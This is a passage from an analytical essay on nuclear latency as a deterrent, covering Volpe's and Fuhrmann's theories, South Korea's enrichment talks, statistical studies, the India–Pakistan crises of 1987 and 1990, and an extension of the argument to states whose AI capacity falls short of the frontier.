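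The case also shows that the lower limit of the middle range is unclear. Japan didn't start building its reprocessing plant until 1971 or operating it until 1977, long after the bargain. Volpe still counts Japan as having enough capacity in the 1960s because it was very likely to succeed. He counts South Korea as having too little in the 1970s, when it was also trying to acquire a French-designed plant. The main difference was that the United States could still stop South Korea.

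### Fuhrmann's reply

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann disputes that a state can be too close to a bomb to have leverage, because he thinks visible restraint can still reassure others after the state has produced bomb material. Volpe accepts that a treaty can signal restraint, but thinks that by then a state has to give up too much to make the signal convincing. Japan's decades of reprocessing under inspection support Fuhrmann. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal supports both arguments, since it shows that a state with an advanced nuclear program can make a credible promise but may have to give up a lot to do so.

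Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree partly because Fuhrmann is writing about deterrence and Volpe about compellence. A state that wants a concession must convince its protector that granting it will change what the state does. Good behaviour lowers *r*, the chance that the ally builds a bomb after getting what it wants, but it can also lower *t*. If nobody expects an ally to arm under any circumstances, it has nothing to offer in return for a concession. Fuhrmann's reply is therefore stronger as a defence of latent deterrence than as an objection to Volpe's account of bargaining.

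### South Korea

In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee wanted to keep American troops in South Korea and obtain new security commitments. He started a small weapons programme and tried to buy the French plant. In 1975 the American ambassador warned that the whole relationship was at stake and that Congress might act against military aid. The United States cut off South Korea's access to reprocessing technology, and Park failed to win any major change in the alliance.

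President Yoon Suk-yeol did somewhat better in January 2023, when he suggested that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons against the North. That April the United States agreed to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which the two governments regularly discuss nuclear weapons, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build any. *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe 2024) describes this as an exchange of assurances, though some people in Seoul thought it a consolation prize. Volpe attributes South Korea's limited gains to its agreements with the United States, which had kept it from going beyond small experiments in enrichment and reprocessing, even though it had an advanced nuclear industry and rockets it could convert to carry warheads.

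Those limits are now under negotiation. The main one, the "123 agreement" (named after a section of the American Atomic Energy Act), requires American consent before South Korea enriches or reprocesses material supplied under it. At a summit in October 2025, Donald Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed to widen South Korea's authority to do both for civil purposes, and also agreed on nuclear-powered submarines. Formal talks to carry out the summit's agreements opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park Ji-won, 2026).

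Progress has been slow. After the first round, Yoo Shin-mo (2026), a diplomatic correspondent for the South Korean news agency Newspim, saw many obstacles ahead, and by mid-July was reporting that the talks on enrichment and reprocessing had run into difficulty. South Korean officials were still bringing up revision of the 123 agreement in September, according to The Korea Times' *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation to discuss alliance* (2026). The summit gave Seoul political support but did not amend the agreement, and any amendment would have to go before Congress.

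The United States may prefer to sell South Korea fuel. *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park Ji-won, 2026) reports that an American official visiting Seoul in October said his government had put about $3 billion into enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad. A reliable foreign supply would weaken the commercial case for a South Korean enrichment plant but not the strategic case.

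The summit promise does not prove that nuclear threats work, because the wider deal also covered tariffs and a South Korean pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States. Saudi Arabia has far less nuclear capacity than South Korea, yet its 2026 agreement with the United States opened a path to enrichment on Saudi soil (Shahid 2026, *The Return of Nuclear Hedging*). Volpe attributes Saudi bargaining power to oil, arms purchases and possible closer ties with China or Russia.

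Volpe warned in 2024 that helping Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium would bring similar demands from allies such as South Korea. *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite* (Noude, 2026) reports that Seoul was asking for the same right by July 2026. If the United States agrees and South Korea builds an enrichment plant, South Korea will move into the range of nuclear capability where Volpe thinks an ally has most leverage, and the concession could make the next demand harder to refuse.

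Meanwhile, American promises in return have lost some of their value. Kim (2025), in *South Korea's Flirtation with Nuclear Latency*, reports growing doubt about the American security guarantee, although Trump has reaffirmed it. In his first term he proposed withdrawing American troops, and South Koreans worry that he might strike a deal with North Korea that removes the threat to American cities but not to theirs. In Narang's terms, a country that stops trusting its protector is moving from insurance hedging to hard hedging. More reassurance may not prevent this. Volpe notes that closer nuclear cooperation could also make South Koreans fear being drawn into an American war.

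### What the ally risks

Sanctions would hurt most allies that are technically able to build a bomb, because these tend to be rich trading countries with large civil nuclear industries. In the 1960s Japan depended on foreign uranium, reactors and export markets, and all its suppliers could have punished it for breaking their conditions. South Korea is similarly exposed today. This dependence also makes a promise of restraint more believable, so an ally that ended its dependence would be less able to reassure others.

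The ally could lose the security guarantee, which is usually worth more than the concession it is asking for. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* quotes Siegfried Hecker, the former director of Los Alamos, as saying that if the Americans did not retaliate, "that takes away a lot of the negatives" for South Korea and Japan. A protector tired of its commitments might even welcome an ally's bomb as a reason to leave, in which case the threat would cause the abandonment it was meant to prevent.

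American tolerance would not remove the danger from neighbours. Richard Samuels, a scholar of Japan quoted in the same article, thinks the Chinese and the Russians are the ones Japan and South Korea would have to convince. Ankit Panda expects that China and Russia might begin with measures short of war, such as cyberattacks. Fuhrmann estimates that a highly industrialised state without enrichment or reprocessing might build a bomb in less than a year if it made the work its top national priority. Israel and the United States needed far less time, only days, to wreck most of Iran's known enrichment capacity.

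South Korea has much stronger conventional forces than Iran had in 2025, and anyone who bombed it now would risk war with the United States. Rushing to build a bomb could put American protection in doubt during the months when South Korea, facing a nuclear-armed North Korea, needed it most.

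## What the historical record shows

The histories of Iran, Japan and South Korea can each be explained in more than one way, because each country's enemies, allies and nuclear plants changed at about the same time. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many countries over many decades. They disagree about whether latency deters, partly because they have measured different things. Historians disagree just as much about India and Pakistan, which from about 1986 to 1998 came closer than any other pair of rivals to each having a virtual arsenal.

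### Two studies with opposite answers

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, searched public records for every enrichment and reprocessing plant that any country began building between 1939 and 2012. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. They then added latency to an existing statistical model of military disputes between 1945 and 2000. Each observation pairs a possible challenger with a possible target in a given year, so Iraq threatening Iran in 1980 is separate from Iran threatening Iraq. The disputes range from threats of force to wars.

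Fuhrmann and Tkach counted a target as latent if it had no nuclear weapons but had at least one working plant, however small. With the other factors in the model held at their averages, a latent target was nearly 40 percent less likely to be challenged. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and it persisted when they allowed for active weapons programmes. They still called their findings "far from definitive", because they had shown a correlation but not its cause.

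The 40 percent reduction is from a very low starting point. *When personalism matters* (2024), which uses much of the same data, puts the chance that a typical state without latency starts a dispute with a given other state in a given year at about 1.5 in 10,000, which the reduction would lower to 0.9 in 10,000. The chance is so small because most pairs of countries, such as Belgium and Bolivia, have nothing to fight about, so an average over all pairs is a poor guide to Israel and Iran.

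*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". It used an expanded version of the same data but a stricter definition of latency. A state had to have a working plant on its own soil of at least pilot scale, the stage between a laboratory and a factory (summarised in Malandra, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency by Mehta and Whitlark*). Only 22 states qualified between 1945 and 2012. Yugoslavia, with its few grams of plutonium, counts as latent only under the looser definition. The paper also covered only disputes in which people died.

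They found no detectable effect of latency on a state's chance of being targeted in such a dispute or on the success of its compellent threats. Latent states were more likely to start disputes and to suffer American economic sanctions.

A study can fail to detect a real effect, especially when the events are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 22 latent states would suffer 22 fatal disputes over the whole period if latency made no difference. Chance alone could easily produce anywhere from about 13 to 31. If latency cut the risk by 40 percent, the expected number would be about 13, but a researcher who saw 13 disputes could not be confident that latency had any effect. Mehta and Whitlark's result is therefore good evidence against a very large deterrent effect and weaker evidence against a moderate one.

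### Fuhrmann's comparison of rivals

For *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann expanded the data to about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He also separated states racing for a bomb from those with restrained programmes, because his theory predicts that latency will help restrained states and may endanger racing ones. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) applies this approach to four outcomes: fatal military disputes, international crises, agreement on foreign policy, and the deployment of American troops.

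The foreign policy test covers pairs of rivals between 1946 and 2010 and measures their agreement by how similarly they voted at the United Nations. Rivals that had plants differ in many other ways from rivals that did not, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Fuhrmann used matching and weighting, which select or give more weight to comparison pairs that resembled the latent ones beforehand. He then compared how much agreement changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences.

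Suppose the agreement score of some rivals rises from 50 to 57 after one of them opens an enrichment plant, while the score of similar rivals without a plant rises from 50 to 52. The estimated effect of the plant is the difference between the two increases, which is 5 points, or about 10 percent. This estimate holds only if both groups' scores would have risen by the same amount without the plant, which nobody can observe.

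Fuhrmann found that the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least the first six years when the new latent state was restrained. They became 10 to 32 percent less similar when that state was racing for a bomb (neither range is a margin of error).

Voting at the United Nations is an indirect measure of deterrence, since a government can vote with its rival more often and still plan to attack it. Restraint also tends to come with other changes that improve relations. Argentina and Brazil, for example, were old rivals that both learned to enrich uranium in the 1980s. They drew closer in the same decade, as both replaced military governments with civilian ones. A pair like that raises the estimated benefit of restrained latency even if their enrichment plants did not contribute to the improvement in relations.

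Fuhrmann found that latent states that showed restraint experienced fewer international crises, and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Those allied with the United States received more American troops, but only after a delay. He found that states that raced for a bomb got far less reliable protection from conflict and crises, faced a significant risk of preventive attack, and set off arms races. The troop finding fits Volpe's account of allies bargaining with their protectors, but the United States also sends troops where danger is growing, and the same danger may lead an ally to want enrichment.

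Fuhrmann regards these statistics as secondary to the book's case studies, some of which show that governments believed in latent deterrence. In a secret 1978 document, Brazil's National Security Council stated that the ability to build a bomb increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. In 1987 the newspaper *El País* reported that Spanish officials thought their own capacity was a powerful deterrent to countries in North Africa. These beliefs help explain why governments pay for the plants. Evidence that the plants deterred anyone would have to come from the other side, such as Moroccan or Algerian records of an attack that was considered and dropped.

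| | Fuhrmann and Tkach | Mehta and Whitlark | Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as latent | Any working plant, even a laboratory | Pilot scale or larger | Any plant, with racing and restrained states separated |
| Main comparison | Pairs of states, 1945–2000 | States with and without latency, 1945–2012 | Change within pairs of rivals, 1946–2010 |
| Outcome | Any military dispute | Fatal disputes, sanctions, aid, success of threats | UN votes, crises, fatal disputes, US troops |
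| Result | Nearly 40 percent fewer challenges | No deterrence, more sanctions | Benefits with restraint, dangers without it |

### Why the results differ

Latency might deter minor challenges but not serious ones. That would explain why it seemed to deter disputes when Fuhrmann and Tkach counted all of them, but not when Mehta and Whitlark counted only fatal ones. But this would be an odd pattern for latent deterrence, because a threat to build a bomb is more believable when the stakes are high.

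The size of the plants raises a similar doubt. If latency deters because a state could build a bomb soon, larger plants should deter more than laboratories, yet the study that included laboratories found a deterrent effect and the one that left them out did not. This suggests that something else about countries with small nuclear laboratories, such as their wealth or their allies, may have kept them out of conflict. It doesn't prove that the first result is spurious, because the two studies differ in several other respects.

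Averaging over different kinds of programme could also hide a real effect. For example, two groups of latent states might each have suffered ten disputes without their plants. If the restrained group suffers six with them and the racing group fourteen, the total is still twenty, and a researcher who doesn't separate the groups will find that latency makes no difference. Mehta and Whitlark's result is therefore compatible with Fuhrmann's theory, but it is also what one would expect if latency had no effect.

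Secrecy may be another reason the average effect is weak, since 21 of the 31 countries in the 2015 data built at least one plant in secret. A state whose only plant is secret counts as latent from the day the plant opens, even if its enemies learn of it ten years later.

Mehta and Whitlark have since become more open to the other view. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) says that the deterrent benefits of latency "may be overstated" and calls for more research. With Eleonora Mattiacci, they also found that the United States was more likely to cooperate with latent states that had open programmes. This is close to Fuhrmann's finding about restraint, since an open programme is usually easier to trust.

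Few independent researchers have tested any of these results. *When personalism matters*, published in print in March 2026, comes closest to checking the 2015 finding. It also associates latency with a lower chance of being challenged, even when it compares each pair of countries only with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on permanent features of a pair, such as distance. But the study uses Fuhrmann and Tkach's latency data, so any errors in those data would carry over, and some versions of the result are barely statistically significant. Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom, using different methods, found that latency had no effect on whether a country was targeted.

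Both newer studies are mainly about who starts disputes. *When personalism matters* found that latent states were about 40 percent more likely than others to start one, and that the effect came largely from dictatorships where a single leader faced few checks on his power. Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom (2024), in *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement*, found that hawkish leaders started more disputes than dovish ones only in states without latency. If latency does protect a state, some leaders may use that protection to threaten their neighbours, so fewer attacks on latent states would not necessarily mean fewer disputes overall.

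Reviewers of Fuhrmann's book have been favourable. The sharpest challenge to it has come from Brewer's study of Iran.

### What the numbers cannot settle

Countries choose whether to become latent, and the reasons for their choice also affect how likely they are to be attacked. Whitlark and Mehta find that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity drive states towards latency, and that energy needs generally don't. Of the 32 countries they count as latent at any time, all but five had a weapons programme at some point.

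Comparing latent states with others can make latency look useless even when it works. Suppose a state with hostile neighbours has a 10 percent chance of a dispute each year, and a secure state has a 2 percent chance. If only the threatened state builds an enrichment plant, and the plant lowers its risk to 8 percent, it will still be four times as likely to have a dispute as the secure state. Alliances such as Japan's can bias the comparison the other way, making latency look more effective than it is.

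Researchers can adjust for rivalries and alliances, and difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between countries, but timing is harder to account for. Researchers who compared Iran before and after its uranium build-up would tend to treat danger that was already coming as an effect of the uranium.

The number of cases is also much smaller than the number of observations. A data set of country pairs may contain hundreds of thousands of rows, but Japan's decision to reprocess plutonium is still one decision, even if it appears in many rows. Splitting 33 countries into restrained and racing programmes, and excluding the years after some of them got the bomb, leaves few in each group, so reclassifying one or two countries could affect the results a good deal.

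Restraint is the hardest thing to classify. Fuhrmann codes it by what the latent state was doing, but his theory depends on what its rivals believed, and he acknowledges that even officials within one government disagree about a rival's intentions. He also observes that countries have rarely abandoned an all-out effort to build a bomb, and that many apparent reversals were hedging from the start. He may be right, but if a researcher treats stopping as evidence that a country was never racing, restrained programmes will look safer than they seemed at the time. A government deciding today whether to start enrichment doesn't know how historians will later classify its programme.

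Successful deterrence is hard to measure because a year without an attack may mean that a challenger was deterred or that it never wanted to attack. Statistics can show that latent states had fewer disputes than similar states, but identifying the attacks that latency prevented requires studying crises in which a challenger had a reason to attack and held back.

Fuhrmann thinks his findings give some reason to believe that latent deterrence could also work in a disarmed world. His data are only indirect evidence, because they come from a world where several states have always had finished weapons. South Asia before 1998 is more relevant, since neither India nor Pakistan had openly assembled any.

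### What India and Pakistan could assemble

India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and had plutonium from reactors that the IAEA did not inspect. Pakistan, which had lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971, enriched uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad. By about 1987 it could probably have produced a crude bomb. In March 1987 its military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build one whenever it wished. In 1992 its foreign secretary said that it had components, including bomb cores, that would make a device if assembled.

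Levite and Dalton's estimate that both countries were hours or days from a working bomb applies to the 1990s. India would have needed longer in the 1980s. Its prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, seems to have approved work on a deliverable weapon only around 1989. Indian scientists kept the plutonium cores and the explosives apart, with different organisations. A country that can assemble a device in days may still need years to fit it to an aircraft, and India's air force probably had no reliable way to drop a bomb until the mid-1990s.

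India and Pakistan also gave their plants some protection by agreeing in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992. An agreement offers weaker protection than Drell and Jeanloz's tunnels, but India and Pakistan have kept this one through several crises.

In 1993, George Perkovich proposed turning the situation into a policy, which he called "non-weaponized deterrence". Each country would deter the other through its known ability to build nuclear weapons quickly, and both would agree not to assemble or deploy any. He presented this as a third way between open arsenals and a complete renunciation that neither government would accept.

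Jasjit Singh, a retired Indian air commodore who directed a defence institute in New Delhi, argued for "recessed deterrence". India would have everything it needed for a nuclear force, including the means of delivery, but would not field it unless its security got worse. Perkovich emphasised the limits that both sides would accept, while Singh emphasised how ready India should be. A Pakistani general could take some comfort from Perkovich's arrangement, but under Singh's he would have to assume that India could have a working force within weeks.

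### The crises of 1987 and 1990

In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, in the desert near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved armoured forces towards Indian Punjab, where the Indian government was fighting a Sikh insurgency. India rushed troops there in January. In early February the two governments agreed to pull back in stages.

The timing of the nuclear threat in this crisis makes it hard to credit the threat with the withdrawal. On 28 January Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the Kahuta plant, told the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar that Pakistan had the bomb and would use it if its existence was threatened. But the interview appeared in a London newspaper only on 1 March, after the agreement to withdraw. Indian leaders may still have worried about Kahuta before the interview was published. Some accounts even suggest that the Indian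 army chief, General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, wanted a war that would destroy Pakistan's nuclear plants before it could build an arsenal, in which case Pakistan's nuclear capacity was an incentive to attack.

The 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan began with a Pakistani-supported uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Both countries moved troops, and their leaders spoke publicly of war. In May, President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to Islamabad and New Delhi. The tension eased within weeks.

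Three years later the journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in the *New Yorker* that India and Pakistan had nearly fought a nuclear war. He reported that Pakistan had openly deployed its main tank units along the border and secretly put its nuclear weapons on alert, convincing the Bush administration that a nuclear exchange was close. In *Nuclear deterrence in South Asia*, the political scientist Devin Hagerty agreed that a fourth war between the two countries had been possible but found little evidence for Hersh's account of the nuclear danger. American diplomats who had served in the region also disputed it, and American military attachés who toured the border areas during the crisis had seen no preparations for an immediate war.

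Hagerty argued that both sides' nuclear capacity had made them cautious. Each knew that the other could assemble weapons, but not exactly how many or how fast, and neither could be sure of destroying them all. On this view, unassembled weapons deterred in much the same way as finished ones. He added that the crisis cast doubt on the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", the idea that two nuclear states in a crisis will feel strong and perhaps irresistible pressure to strike first.

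The case against striking first was strong. But critics of nuclear proliferation mostly say that crisis pressure makes a first strike more likely, and few call it inevitable. Even if each crisis carried a frighteningly high 10 percent risk of a nuclear strike, there would be an 81 percent chance of two crises passing without one. Two peaceful outcomes are therefore too few to show whether an arrangement is safe or very dangerous.

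Others credit the United States. Gates reportedly told Pakistan's leaders that they would lose any war and could expect no American help, and he warned the Indians that a war might become nuclear. His visit gave both governments an excuse to step back without appearing to yield to each other. But he went in large part because of fear of a nuclear war, so the visit's effect is hard to separate from that of Pakistan's nuclear capacity. Narang has argued that Pakistan wanted its capacity to alarm Washington into restraining India. Iran may have benefited similarly from American pressure on Israel in October 2024.

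Still others doubt that war was likely. In a study for the Stimson Center, the Indian security analyst P. R. Chari refers to the "alleged nuclear dimension" of the crisis. *Perception, Politics and Security in South Asia*, which he wrote with Pervaiz Iqbal Cheema and Stephen Cohen, describes the crisis as a series of actions, statements and perceptions that affected one another over four months. If there was no single moment when someone decided against war, it is hard to say what prevented it.

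The longer record also gives Hagerty's argument little support. India and Pakistan fought no full-scale war between 1986 and 1998, but they also fought none between 1971 and 1986, when Pakistan had no bomb to assemble. India had won decisively in 1971, so Pakistan had good reason to avoid another full-scale war with or without nuclear weapons.

His explanation is still plausible for India's restraint in 1990. India had the stronger army and a serious grievance, since Pakistan was helping insurgents on territory that India held. Similar infiltration had led to war in 1965, but this time India did not cross the border. The main changes since 1965 included a possible Pakistani bomb, American diplomacy and a weak coalition government in New Delhi. The evidence supports the view that Pakistan's capacity contributed to Indian caution, but does not show that it was decisive.

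*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) argues that the danger of nuclear war in South Asia makes conventional conflict easier. In Kapur's account, fear of escalation makes India hesitate to retaliate fully, so Pakistan can make limited attacks, which also draw international attention to Kashmir. Most scholars had instead explained the continuing violence by the stability/instability paradox, in which two sides feel free to fight small wars because they are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons. Kapur was writing after the tests of 1998, but Pakistan's support for the uprising in Kashmir from 1989 fits the same pattern.

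Pakistan's work on bomb cores may be the most important event of 1990 for the argument about a race to rebuild. American officials concluded that Pakistan had machined enriched uranium into cores, reportedly during the crisis that spring. In October Bush could no longer give Congress the legally required certification that Pakistan had no nuclear device, so the United States cut off military aid and most economic aid. Nobody launched a first strike, as Hagerty says. Yet if the reports are right, Pakistan responded to the danger of war by moving closer to a finished weapon, as Schelling would have expected, and it kept the cores afterwards. The aid cut-off also illustrates Mehta and Whitlark's finding that latent states attract American sanctions.

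### Why the arrangement ended

No treaty held India and Pakistan to non-weaponized deterrence, and China gave India a reason to abandon it that had little to do with Pakistan. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. An arrangement that left both India and Pakistan without assembled weapons did nothing about the Chinese arsenal. When India tested in 1998, its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, cited China as a principal reason in a letter to President Bill Clinton.

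International efforts to stop nuclear testing also gave India more reason to test soon. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, which left India permanently outside the group of recognised nuclear powers. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature the next year. India refused to sign, but its scientists could expect growing pressure never to test again, and they had tested only one device, in 1974. As the people who had worked on that test retired, India would have to rely more on trust that its untested designs worked. Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao prepared to test in late 1995 but gave up after American satellites detected the preparations and the United States objected.

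The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted an open arsenal, came to power in India in March 1998. Pakistan tested a new medium-range missile in April, and India announced five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May. The scientists who had built the devices enthusiastically supported the tests. They resembled the "arsenal-keepers" whom Müller expected to resist giving up the last of a virtual arsenal, but they wanted to turn India's into a real one.

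Pakistan tested on 28 May, 17 days after India, despite American offers of aid if it refrained. That interval is the best available measure of how fast a prepared country can respond to a rival's breakout, though Pakistan already had the components and needed the time mainly to prepare a test. Pakistan responded almost exactly as Schell had predicted, but the prospect of that response had not deterred India.

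One reason is that India wanted the bomb for purposes that a Pakistani bomb would not defeat, including deterring China and being recognized as a great power. Ford identified this gap in Schell's argument. Another reason is that Indian leaders already regarded Pakistan as effectively a nuclear power. In the inequality for deterrence, *p* and *q* were almost equal, so Pakistan's threat to build openly what India assumed it already had added very little punishment. Virtual arsenals that are hours from completion may be especially bad at deterring breakout because each side has already adjusted to most of what the other could threaten.

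India and Pakistan continued to have military crises after they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil, and the two countries fought a limited war. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists further crises in 2001 to 2002, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, with India widening its response to terrorism in the last three. It credits nuclear weapons with helping to prevent a full-scale war since 1998. But there was also no full-scale war in the years leading up to the tests, when fewer weapons could have been launched by mistake.

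## Whether states can deter with AI capacity short of the frontier

Many countries have computer chips, electricity and trained researchers but no system at the AI frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence, released or not). Their position resembles nuclear latency, and they might hope to use it to deter rivals in the same way. Pakistan answered India's 1998 nuclear tests in 17 days, and from then on both countries were openly nuclear powers. But a state that answered a rival's advance in AI might find that the rival had advanced again in the meantime. Fuhrmann also developed his theory for enrichment and reprocessing plants, and there is no history of AI crises to test it against, so any answer about who could deter whom is an inference from the nuclear case.

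### Plants, chips and copies

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and running many copies takes more of both.

| For a bomb | For a leading AI system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment or reprocessing plant | Chips, data centres and power | Data centres have everyday commercial uses, so they reveal little about intentions |
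| Weapons designers and machinists | Researchers, engineers and published methods | Much of the knowledge is public, but the leaders keep their newest methods secret |
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Model weights | Copies cost almost nothing, but old weights lose value as better models appear |

Data centres are the closest AI equivalent of an enrichment plant. They are expensive and slow to build, and the largest are hard to hide because each draws as much electricity as a city. A state behind the frontier also has to import most of its chips, since American companies design the best ones and a single Taiwanese company makes most of them. Those suppliers could cut it off, as Japan's uranium suppliers could have done in the 1960s. But a data centre alarms other governments much less than an enrichment plant. It breaks no treaty and may make a profit, so building one doesn't carry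 the risk that, in Fuhrmann's theory, makes an enrichment plant good evidence of a government's resolve.

Anyone can learn the standard methods of AI from papers and free code, but the newest methods are harder to get. In November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that outside evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Good methods can also make up for some missing hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

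Of the ingredients of AI capacity, model weights differ most from their nuclear counterpart, fissile material. The Soviet fuel at Vinča was enough for one or two bombs, and Yugoslavia could have used it only once. A country that obtains a model's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow, and the original owner still has the model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Some developers also let anyone download their models' weights, which is more than nuclear suppliers have usually been willing to share, so a state can start from a capable system without having trained one.

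A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, whatever anyone has built since, so the technical goal for a state seeking a bomb stays the same. The AI frontier keeps advancing, and a model that led the field two years ago may be little use against today's leading model.

### A six-month gap

Measure progress by what developers used to achieve in an ordinary month, and suppose that a follower is 6 months behind. If the leader now moves at twice the ordinary pace and the follower at the ordinary pace, then over the next 6 months the leader makes 12 months of ordinary progress and the follower makes 6. The gap grows to 6 + 12 − 6 = 12 months. In general, if the leader moves *m* times as fast as the follower, a gap that starts at *g* months will after *t* months be

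*g* + (*m* − 1)*t*.

The follower would then need a year to reach the leader's current position, and by that time the gap would be 24 months. In the earlier example of a race to rebuild nuclear weapons, the rival's monopoly ended when the slower country finished on day 50, but a country that is behind in AI may never catch up.

The factor of two is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems. After eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3, so the gap in the example could be anywhere from 7.8 to 18 months after six months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that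 the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that the findings may not apply to messier real-world work. Because of redactions, outsiders also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

Most importantly for followers, METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If a follower speeds up just as much, it stays 6 months of ordinary progress behind but can cover that distance in 3 months. Whether it can speed up depends on where the leader's extra speed comes from. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI that helps with the research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate how much help that implies. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three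 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the required speedup in algorithms. She settles on about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she calls her figure very uncertain. If the figure is even roughly right, a follower could not keep up by hiring. The follower would need AI systems about as good as those the leader uses internally, which are often better than any the leader has released.

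The follower can also catch up by copying. Wildeford and Delaney note that China stayed only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. A follower that stole the leader's best weights would close the gap at once and could use the stolen model to speed up its own research. It would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale, and it would fall behind again if it could not improve the model as fast as the leader. The gap in the example is therefore a warning about what happens if the leader keeps improving faster and protects its secrets.

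### The three threats without a bomb

A follower's equivalent of the threat to build would be a threat to make reaching the frontier a national priority if a rival attacks it or cuts off its chips. This threat is weak because the rival will expect the follower to go as fast as it can anyway. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a race at 0.9 if it provokes the follower and 0.8 if it doesn't. If a follower at the frontier would do the rival harm of 100, provocation adds only 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the expected harm, so the threat deters only a rival that stood to gain less than 10. AI has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that a follower could join to signal restraint, and a government that held back would give up profits and medical advances as well as military power.

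Racing is also dangerous for the country that does it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that would motivate the United States to race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. If winning would bring a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to go to war before the race is won, and a country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. This danger makes a threat to race harder to believe, much as the cost of a bomb makes a hedging state's threat to build one harder to believe. But other countries would share the danger, so a leading country that feared an accident in a rival's laboratory might make concessions to avoid a race. The threat could also work between two countries behind the frontier, since neither would start far behind the other. An ally might use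 it as leverage over its protector, as Japan used its nuclear industry, though the protector could respond by withholding chips.

A state behind the frontier could also threaten to build a strong AI system and use it later in the same conflict, for example to attack power grids and banks. Delay weakens this threat more than it weakens the nuclear version, because the leader uses its own AI to improve its defences in the meantime, so a cyberattack that comes a year late does less harm.

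Whether a state behind the frontier can deter with AI depends on whether it must be ahead of its enemy or only reach a certain level of capability. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, asks whether AI that matches humans at all tasks will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread the means of destruction to more people. If it mainly spreads them, there may be a fixed level of capability at which a state can do terrible damage whatever AI its enemy has, perhaps because defending every hospital and water company is much harder than attacking one. A follower that could reach that level within months would have something quite close to a latent nuclear deterrent. If instead the leader's advantage lets it block every attack, a follower's AI would have very little deterrent value. Nobody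 knows which is right, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks, biological weapons and conventional war.

Of the ways nuclear latency deters, doubt about what a state can do carries over best to AI, at least for a large country. A rival can count data centres from satellites but can't see how good the models inside them are. According to Mowshowitz, people who looked only at publicly released models could reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump. The steady acceleration became clear only with data on its internal models. Released models are also hard to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Intelligence agencies could misjudge a rival's progress for the same reasons.

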